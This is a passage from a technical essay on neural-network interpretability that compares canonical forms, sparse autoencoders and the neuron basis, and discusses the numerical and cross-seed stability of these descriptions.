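Tensor similarity detected the change without any images. The ordinary cosine similarity between weights also detected it, but less clearly. Choosing the output for 9 requires knowing the attack's target, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that this would be cheating unless one had first found that output by other means. A defender also needs a checkpoint from before the attack. Learning a new digit produces a gap too, so a gap shows that the function has changed but not that anyone tampered with it.

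The largest model was a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 4 billion tokens. The other measures separated only the earliest of its 101 checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several distinct phases, and the model's predictions of short word sequences also kept changing for most of training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not investigate what the phases correspond to. A reader of their post objected that much of the measured difference in a language model could come from its behaviour on random strings. The team replied that they wanted to detect such differences, and that a metric based on real data could give those differences less weight.

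To check how much the Gaussian assumption matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small one-layer networks on nine input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them, but 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10. The Gaussian metric treats this input as varying, so it gives weight to parts of the function that the data never reach.

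### Same function, different mechanism

One network can compute x₁x₂ with a single unit, while another computes it as (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4 with two. Their symmetrised tensors are identical, so the score is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want the score to be the same whether a computation occupies one neuron or many. But the score discards information that a researcher needs to work out which steps a network takes. The recursion gives a score of 0 to the two networks that compute x₁²x₂² differently, but it doesn't distinguish the one-unit and two-unit versions of x₁x₂, so it isn't a reliable test of mechanism either.

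Modular addition is the best-known case of networks that reach the same answers in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that such networks learn. Both represent the numbers a and b as points on a circle, at angles ka and kb for a few frequencies k. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle k(a + b), and gives each candidate answer c the score cos k(a + b − c). The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the result. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes out its score as

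|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos k(a + b − c).

The extra factor arises because the average of two points on a circle lies closer to the centre the further apart the points are. If ka and kb differ by 120 degrees, the factor is one half. Both algorithms favour c = a + b, so comparing their final answers would not distinguish them, but comparing their scores would.

Fitting formulas to a network is a weaker test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the components of either algorithm explain 81 percent of the variance in an artificial example of the other. A better test holds a − b fixed and measures how much the correct answer's score still varies, relative to its total variation. In the Pizza algorithm, most of the variation comes from a − b, so little remains when a − b is fixed. The ratio was 0.17 for a Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network.

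Whether these are two mechanisms depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the frequencies together identify one. Pizza units look almost the same as simpler ones after a suitable relabelling of the inputs.

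Even one network with fixed coordinates can have several valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list its subnetworks and the possible readings of each as logic gates. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and a single subnetwork often had several consistent readings. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at more than one location in the network. Removing the gauge freedom would not resolve this ambiguity, because it arises within a single set of weights.

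*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares the whole families of circuits that could implement each interpretation on a given architecture, rather than individual circuits. It treats two interpretations as equivalent when their implementations are equivalent.

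## Orthogonal axes, neurons and sparse features

The main objection to treating canonical axes as concepts is that a canonical form can single out one basis without giving an interpretable one. Interpretability researchers look for *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in a hidden layer. Training does not require these directions to be perpendicular, but singular vectors always are. The SVD also orders its vectors by singular value, and a feature that is active on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to an average, however much it matters when it appears.

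### Two features in a plane

Suppose a two-dimensional hidden layer represents one feature along f₁ = (1, 0) and another along f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away. Exactly one of them is active on each input, and each is active half the time, so the hidden vector h is always f₁ or f₂. The average of hhᵀ is

C = ½(f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ),

which has rows (0.68, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. The first principal axis lies exactly halfway between the two features, and the second is perpendicular to it. Someone who studied the first axis would find it equally active on every input. Dropping the second would preserve 80 percent of the mean squared length, but f₁ and f₂ would become the same vector.

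A sparsity criterion finds the features instead. We write h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂, where the axes a₁ and a₂ are unit vectors that need not be perpendicular, and choose the axes that minimise the average of |c₁| + |c₂|. Because h has length 1, this sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when h lies along one of the axes. The average is therefore smallest only when the axes are f₁ and f₂, up to order and sign.

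| Axes | Coordinates of f₁ | Coordinates of f₂ | Average sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal axes | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, −0.45) | 1.34 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

No perpendicular pair of axes does better than 1.2, which requires placing one axis on a feature and missing the other.

### More features than dimensions

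A network may also represent more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −½. Each feature's reading is the ReLU of the inner product between h and that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so each active feature appears at half its strength. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. In d dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d, so a wide layer can hold very many sparse features.

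A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover such features. Its encoder computes m strengths c = ReLU(Eh + b), and its decoder rebuilds h as Fc, where the m columns of F are the dictionary's directions.

An overcomplete dictionary, with m larger than d, is not a choice of gauge because it is not an invertible change of basis. FE can be the d by d identity, but EF has rank at most d, so it cannot be the m by m identity. The hidden vector h therefore does not determine the strengths by itself. For instance, the three directions in the plane add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths leaves h unchanged. Choosing which strengths to report requires the preference for few active features.

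Trained autoencoders also change the network's output, which a gauge transformation preserves exactly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining a whole circuit would require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

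Learning a dictionary still requires choosing an inner product. Training an autoencoder minimises the squared length of h − Fc, which a rotation preserves but a general invertible matrix does not. This causes little trouble in a residual stream with its gains folded in. On a linear connection, however, two equivalent networks can lead to different dictionaries, in addition to the differences between autoencoder training runs.

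### The case for neurons

The hidden units of an MLP layer, which interpretability researchers call *neurons*, need no canonical form, because the elementwise nonlinearity already fixes their axes up to order and scale.

In the gated layers of most current language models, a neuron computes s(g·x)(u·x), where s is a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies an output vector w by the result, and adds that to the residual stream. The only continuous freedom is to multiply u by a nonzero constant and divide w by it. A negative constant swaps the neuron's positive and negative activations. Researchers can therefore study the two signs separately, but which one they call positive is a convention.

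Axes that the architecture singles out need not be interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

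Several studies in 2026 reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used these neurons to trace circuits through language models.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) goes further and argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the early examples. In one of them, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

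Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original model. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If lack of room caused superposition, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts together instead.

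The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90 percent of these units have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Results from 2023 were far lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

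Part of the change depends on what counts as one concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata considers this one concept that grew, though a rater who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for calling a neuron polysemantic and on how weak an activation one counts.

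#### What a neuron writes

The standard way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at its output instead. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream, so it may have one effect even if many kinds of text trigger it. They interpret these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

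One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output promotes "John" both times. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Skip connections force all layers to share one coordinate system, but they do not force a direction to mean the same thing in every layer, so this consistency comes from training. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons generally represent concepts related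 to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons are useful. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained vectors.

#### How many neurons matter

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's more technical evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

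They then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Given only this description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but that some are polysemantic.

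*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
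|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons, compared with Goodfire's 7.8 percent. Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 percent with all of them ranked together. An explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons for one token is too long for a person to follow, even if every neuron has a clear label.

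Other critics doubt how much the labels explain. According to the MIT Technology Review article, as quoted in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's original purpose was to find unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. Audits on ordinary text give weaker evidence about such behaviour.

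*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in several language models, even the neurons most important for a concept are consistently polysemantic. But different concepts activated the same neuron in different ranges, with little overlap. If so, a neuron's axis can be the right one to study even though the neuron can't be correctly labeled with a single concept.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors does not expect it in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This division matches the gauge freedom. The architecture gives the neurons their own axes, so an analyst can start with those. The residual stream can be rotated freely once its gains are folded in, so there is less reason to expect one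 feature per coordinate there, although Adam's updates do depend on the stream's axes.

### When a layer determines its own units

Bilinear layers offer another way to find axes that are not perpendicular, because a third-order tensor can often be written as a sum of outer products in essentially only one way, even without requiring the vectors to be orthogonal. A matrix can be written as a sum of columns times rows in many ways. The 2 by 2 identity, for example, equals aaᵀ + bbᵀ for every perpendicular pair of unit vectors a and b. The SVD narrows the options by requiring orthogonality, but for the identity this still leaves many possible sums.

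Write a third-order tensor as a sum of R terms,

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ Aᵢᵣ Bⱼᵣ Cₖᵣ.

The *Kruskal rank* of A is the largest number k such that every set of k columns of A is linearly independent. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that if the Kruskal ranks satisfy

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then every decomposition of T into R terms has the same terms, possibly in a different order. The only other freedom is to rescale the three vectors within a term.

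Consider a layer with two units that compute (f₁·x)² and (f₂·x)², with the same f₁ and f₂ as before. Let its first output be the sum of the two units, and its second output the first unit plus twice the second. The interaction matrices are

- M₁, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and
- M₂, with rows (1.72, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.28).

The eigenvectors of M₁ are the perpendicular pair that principal components gave, halfway between the features. M₂ has a different perpendicular pair of eigenvectors, which also don't point along the features. But M₂M₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 0.75) and (0, 2), and its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (3, 4), point along f₁ and f₂.

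This works because M₁ = FFᵀ and M₂ = F diag(1, 2) Fᵀ, where the columns of F are f₁ and f₂, so M₂M₁⁻¹ = F diag(1, 2) F⁻¹. All three Kruskal ranks are 2, so their sum is 6, the minimum required. A change of the input coordinates changes M₂M₁⁻¹ only by a similarity transformation, so the method finds the same units in every gauge. The eigenvectors of a single interaction matrix don't have this property.

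For units that multiply two different projections, (u·x)(v·x), only the symmetrised interaction matrices affect the output, so Kruskal's theorem does not apply to the function directly. But if all the weight vectors are linearly independent and the ratio of the two output weights differs from unit to unit, the same calculation gives the plane spanned by each unit's u and v. Within that plane, the product (u·x)(v·x) factors into two linear functions in only one way, apart from order and scale. Under these conditions, no other set of the same number of units computes the same layer.

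The decomposition is not unique when two units have proportional output weights, as in x₁² + x₂², because C then has Kruskal rank 1. It is also not unique for any layer with a single output. The eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues compute for one class score therefore give one of many possible decompositions, and only the orthogonality requirement distinguishes it from the others.

Unlike the axes of a basis, the units can outnumber the dimensions. For a layer of squaring units with d inputs, d outputs and weights in general position, Kruskal's condition guarantees that the tensor determines the units if there are at most 3d/2 − 1 of them, or 767 when d is 512. MLP layers often exceed this limit because they have several times as many units as inputs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger layer's tensor may still determine its units. Finding the units from the tensor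 alone can be computationally hard, but a trained layer already provides one decomposition, so a researcher needs the theorem only to rule out others.

### The shortest description

Sparsity and low rank both shorten a description, so we could choose among equivalent descriptions by their length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) develops this idea using the *minimum description length* principle, which is to choose the explanation that takes the fewest bits.

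In the two-feature example, suppose the strength of the active feature varies and takes 8 bits to store. With principal axes, each hidden vector has two nonzero coordinates, which take 16 bits if we store them separately. With f₁ and f₂ as axes, each vector takes 9 bits, 1 to identify the active feature and 8 for its strength. Describing these axes requires two angles instead of one, which adds 8 bits if each angle takes 8 bits. Since each vector saves 7 bits, f₁ and f₂ take fewer bits in total once there are at least two vectors.

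Gauderis and colleagues apply the principle to a model's parts. They divide the length of an explanation into two terms. The *representation complexity* L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, and the *interpretation complexity* L_int is the number needed to relate those parts to concepts a person understands. They prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation.

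Suppose one rewrites a model M as M′, which computes the same function and has a smaller L_rep. By this measure, the rewriting gives a more concise explanation exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

Gauderis and colleagues call this the *parsimony criterion*. If the new parts take 1,000 fewer bits to store but 1,500 more bits to explain, the explanation is longer overall. Their example is a rewriting that saves bits by swapping parts that match human concepts linearly for parts that match them nonlinearly.

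A computer can measure L_rep, but L_int depends on the person, so avoiding human judgement requires assuming that compressible descriptions are also understandable. Gauderis and colleagues base this assumption on a conjecture called *explanatory optimism*, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such a system. They propose building the conjecture into the code that assigns lengths, so that a description with a shorter code is never harder to interpret. L_int then never rises when L_rep falls, and every compression satisfies the criterion.

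The paper correctly stresses that its theorems do not assume the conjecture is true. But the guarantee then holds only for codes with this property, and checking whether a code has it requires the same human judgement that the guarantee was meant to replace. The paper reports no experiments, though it cites practical evidence that compression often gives interpretable results.

The code also determines which of the earlier methods gives the shortest description. A truncated canonical form is shortest if the code uses many bits for each bond dimension, and a sparse form is shortest if it uses many bits for each nonzero number. Some comparisons have the same result under any reasonable code, though. For example, the one-unit version of x₁x₂ has a shorter description than the two-unit version, even though tensor similarity treats them as identical.

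### Choosing the rotation by sparsity

One can also combine a canonical form with sparsity by fixing everything except a rotation and then choosing the sparsest rotation. In the two-feature example, whitening divides the first principal coordinate by √0.8 and the second by √0.2. This sends f₁ to (1, 1) and f₂ to (1, −1), which are perpendicular. A rotation by 45 degrees puts each feature on its own axis and reduces each feature's sum of absolute coordinates from 2 to 1.41.

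The features were 53 degrees apart in the original coordinates, so no rotation there could align both with the axes. But f₁ᵀC⁻¹f₂ = 0, so they are perpendicular in the inner product that whitening uses. The objection that features need not be perpendicular therefore depends on which inner product is used. Statisticians use the same two steps in *independent component analysis* to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones.

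On a linear connection, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Put the network into canonical form and drop the directions with negligible Schmidt coefficients.
2. Rescale the remaining axes so that the activations are white over the dataset.
3. Choose the rotation that makes the activations sparsest, and let the neighbouring weights absorb it.

Only the truncation changes the network's output. After the last step, the axes are no longer ordered by size, but one can still compute each new axis's share of the squared norm, and the total is unchanged. One could also choose the rotation that makes the neighbouring weights, rather than the activations, sparsest. In Dooms and colleagues' house-number classifier, the interactions in the first two cores were already mostly sparse with the singular axes, so rotating may not make them much sparser.

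Whitening makes the features perpendicular only if their strengths are uncorrelated. If the correlation between two strengths is ρ, the cosine between the whitened directions is −ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 puts them 120 degrees apart. Features that tend to occur together, such as "French" and "Paris", would not line up with perpendicular axes. The strengths also have to be sparse, or at least not normally distributed. If they are independent and normal, the whitened activations have the same distribution in every direction, and no rotation gives sparser coordinates than another.

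The procedure finds at most d axes, so it can't recover features in superposition. A canonical form can still supply the inner product for an autoencoder trained to find them. If the autoencoder's error is (h − Fc)ᵀG(h − Fc), where G is the matrix for downstream effect, equivalent dictionaries have the same error in every gauge, and errors that hardly affect the output get little weight. The penalty on the strengths must also use a length that does not depend on the gauge, or training could reduce the penalty by rescaling the dictionary's directions.

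## How stable a canonical description is

Even with the gauge fixed, a description of a hidden layer can change because of rounding error, small changes in the weights or data (for example, after a few more training steps), or retraining from another random seed. A description can be stable under one of these but not another. For instance, a program can compute singular vectors to 15 correct digits, yet a 2 percent change in the matrix may rotate them by 38 degrees.

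### Rounding error

Suppose a computer stores a hidden vector h as h + e, where e is an error. Applying an isometry Q gives Qh + Qe. Since Q preserves length, |Qh| = |h| and |Qe| = |e|, so the relative error stays the same. Each further isometry adds its own rounding error but does not magnify existing errors.

A general invertible matrix D can magnify errors in a stored hidden vector h. Its *condition number* κ is its largest singular value, σ_max, divided by its smallest, σ_min. If one stores Dh with relative error u and then applies D⁻¹, the stored error is at most u·σ_max|h|, and D⁻¹ stretches it by at most a factor of 1/σ_min, so the relative error in the recovered h is at most κu. *Rotation Is Token-Blind* (2026) proves that D changes the ratio between the lengths of two hidden vectors by at most a factor of κ, and that κ equals 1 only for an orthogonal matrix or a scalar multiple of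 one.

The matrix D with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has condition number κ ≈ 402. It sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). Rounding to two significant digits changes the second result by about 1 percent and makes it (1, 1) as well, so D⁻¹ then returns (1, 0) for both.

The condition number gives only the worst case, and a non-orthogonal gauge can sometimes reduce rounding error. For 4-bit quantisation of Llama-2-7B, *Transforms for LLM Quantization* reports a perplexity of 5.78 with learned affine maps and 6.10 with a fixed rotation. *LATMiX* (2026) finds that learned invertible transformations work better than orthogonal ones, and that training quickly moves them away from orthogonality.

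#### Whitening

The main practical danger is whitening a layer whose activations hardly vary in some directions. The condition number of C^(−1/2) is the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance C. In Cain's digits network, the condition number was about 49, which is harmless in 32-bit arithmetic, where the relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the smallest eigenvalue were 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest, the condition number would be 100,000 and the error could reach 0.6 percent.

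Computing C makes the problem worse because it squares the singular values of the activation matrix X. Singular values of 1 and 10⁻⁴ become eigenvalues of 1 and 10⁻⁸ in XXᵀ. The smaller eigenvalue is below the rounding error of the larger, so its computed value may be zero or negative.

*COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) shows that this happens in practice. The paper approximates a query matrix W in LLaMA3-1B with lower-rank matrices, chosen to best preserve WX on 64 text samples. Two existing methods that first compute XXᵀ had large errors at every rank, compared with a 64-bit reference. *COALA* instead computes the QR decomposition of Xᵀ, keeps only R, and takes the leading left singular vectors of WRᵀ as the output axes. This requires no matrix inversion and took 196 seconds for the whole model, compared with 274 and 405 for the other two methods. If X is too large for memory, one can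 factor a first block of samples, stack its R on the next block, and factor again.

Hastings' remedy for matrix product states also rearranges the calculation to avoid dividing by small numbers. Another remedy is to add a small constant μ to every eigenvalue of C, which limits κ to √(1 + λ_max/μ), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Parkina and Rakhuba use this kind of regularisation when data are scarce, by appending √μ times the identity to X as extra samples. However, adding μ breaks gauge invariance. A change of basis turns C into DCDᵀ but leaves μI unchanged, so two equivalent networks can get different whitened descriptions. A QR sweep beforehand avoids this by fixing an inner product, so that the only remaining changes of basis are rotations, which do not affect μI.

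### Small changes in weights or data

Canonical axes are eigenvectors of a Gram matrix, so their stability depends on how eigenvectors respond when the matrix changes. The standard result is a theorem that Davis and Kahan proved in 1970. Let a symmetric matrix S change to S + E, let ‖E‖ be the largest factor by which E stretches any vector, and let g be the gap between one eigenvalue of S and its nearest neighbour. The angle θ between the old and new eigenvectors then satisfies

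sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g.

*A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) gives a version of the theorem that needs only the eigenvalue gap in the original matrix, while the classical statement uses eigenvalues of both the original and the disturbed matrix. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares the gap to a signal and the disturbance to noise. An axis is stable if the gap is much larger than the disturbance.

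In two dimensions one can calculate the angle exactly. If S is diagonal with entries a > b, and the disturbance puts c in both off-diagonal positions, the axes turn by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b).

| Diagonal of S | Disturbance c | New eigenvalues | Axes turn by | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.016, 0.974 | 38° | None |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.001, 0.499 | 2.3° | 4.6° |

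For the first matrix, the theorem gives only the bound sin θ ≤ 4, which holds for any angle. If the diagonal entries were equal, even the smallest off-diagonal disturbance would turn the axes by 45 degrees. The eigenvalues are reliable even when the axes are not, because none can move by more than ‖E‖, which is 0.02 in both rows.

The theorem bounds the effect of the worst possible disturbance of a given size. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) proves a tighter bound for moderate gaps when the disturbance is uncorrelated with the matrix, as sampling noise may be. Even with a tighter bound, individual axes are not uniquely determined when their eigenvalues are equal.

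#### Clusters of singular values

The same theorem holds for a group of eigenvectors, however close together their eigenvalues are. In this case, g is the gap between the group's eigenvalues and all the others, and θ is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces.

Suppose S has diagonal entries 1.00, 0.99 and 0.50, and the disturbance puts 0.02 in every off-diagonal position. The first axis turns by about 38 degrees, but the plane of the first two axes tilts by only 3.1 degrees. Describing the plane instead of naming each axis separately avoids having to rename the axes after this small change.

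This suggests a rule for reporting canonical axes.

1. Fix the inner product, then compute the Gram matrix on each half of the data. Half the norm of the difference is an estimate ε of the sampling error in the full result.
2. List the eigenvalues in order, and start a new group wherever the gap exceeds 10ε. The theorem then keeps each group's subspace within about 12 degrees.
3. Interpret an axis individually only if it is alone in its group. Otherwise, report the subspace.
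4. Truncate only between groups.

With eigenvalues 4.00, 2.03, 2.00, 1.97 and 0.50 and ε = 0.02, the rule gives one axis, a three-dimensional subspace and another axis. Keeping exactly two or three dimensions would split the subspace, and different samples could split it differently. If the Gram matrix comes from weights alone, one can estimate ε by making a change to the weights that should not matter, such as rounding them to 16 bits.

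A convenient way to report a subspace is to give its projection matrix VVᵀ, where the columns of V are orthonormal axes for the subspace. Rotating those axes within the subspace replaces V with VO and leaves the projection unchanged, since OOᵀ = I. Two subspaces can be compared using the singular values of VᵀV′, which are the cosines of their *principal angles*. *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) shows that the squared distance between the two projection matrices is twice the sum of the squared sines of these angles. Choosing individual axes inside a group requires another criterion, such as sparsity.

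### Retraining from another seed

Researchers use "stability across seeds" to describe two different experiments. In one, they train the network again and compare the two networks. In the other, they keep the network fixed and rerun only the interpretability method, so any difference in the results must come from the method.

#### Neurons and subspaces

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Since the order of neurons is arbitrary, they paired each neuron in one model with the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the matching after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, which approximates a rotation of the layer, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. This comparison tests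 whether the neurons' own axes recur across models or only the space they span. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model (1.3 percent) exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.2 percent in the small model. These neurons usually had clear interpretations and were active less often than others in their layer.

The small share of neurons with close matches may overstate how much the networks differ. If two neurons in one network split a task differently from two neurons in another, neither has a close match, although the two pairs may carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same low-dimensional subspaces in separately trained networks, but not the same basis vectors. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues matched whole layers across seeds using CKA, which ignores rotations. Individual directions can also recur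 when a few of them dominate, as the top eigenvectors do in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers.

Some differences between networks are probably real. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different seeds. Two-dimensional maps of their tokens had nearly the same overall shape, but in only two of the models did a cluster of tokens split off from the main body during training. The cause is unknown. Networks trained on modular addition can also learn different algorithms, either Clock or Pizza.

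#### Sparse autoencoder features

The best evidence about methods comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

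Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of several sparsity levels. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which two features match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. All four studies set the threshold at 0.7 and used autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features for each token.

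| Study | Network | Requirement | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Match in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | Match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 64 | Match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 256 | Match in both other runs | 3% |
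| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several language models | Mutual nearest neighbours | 1.1–3.9% |

The percentages depend heavily on the matching rule, the dictionary size and k, so none of them is a property of a network. At k = 256, for example, only 21 percent of the features in Lim and colleagues' autoencoder fired often enough to analyse, and 16 percent of those were stable. The three studies by Paulo, Gerasimov and Lim and their coauthors each used the same data order in every run, which probably makes the features easier to match.

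Autoencoders can be made more consistent, but they then reconstruct the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 percent of features were stable in an older design that penalises the sum of the feature strengths, at a sparsity similar to that of the top-k design. However, the older design explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for top-k. More training also helps, but about 8 percent of features remained unstable (reappearing in at most 5 percent of runs) even after 10 billion tokens.

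Stability does seem to reflect something about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. In the trained model, removing stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even after accounting for how often the features fire. Lim and colleagues could predict from a single run which features would recur. Their best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to their expectation, features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones.

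#### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features come from different choices of basis within the same subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across runs than expected by chance. The plane is analogous to the subspace spanned by singular vectors with near-equal singular values.

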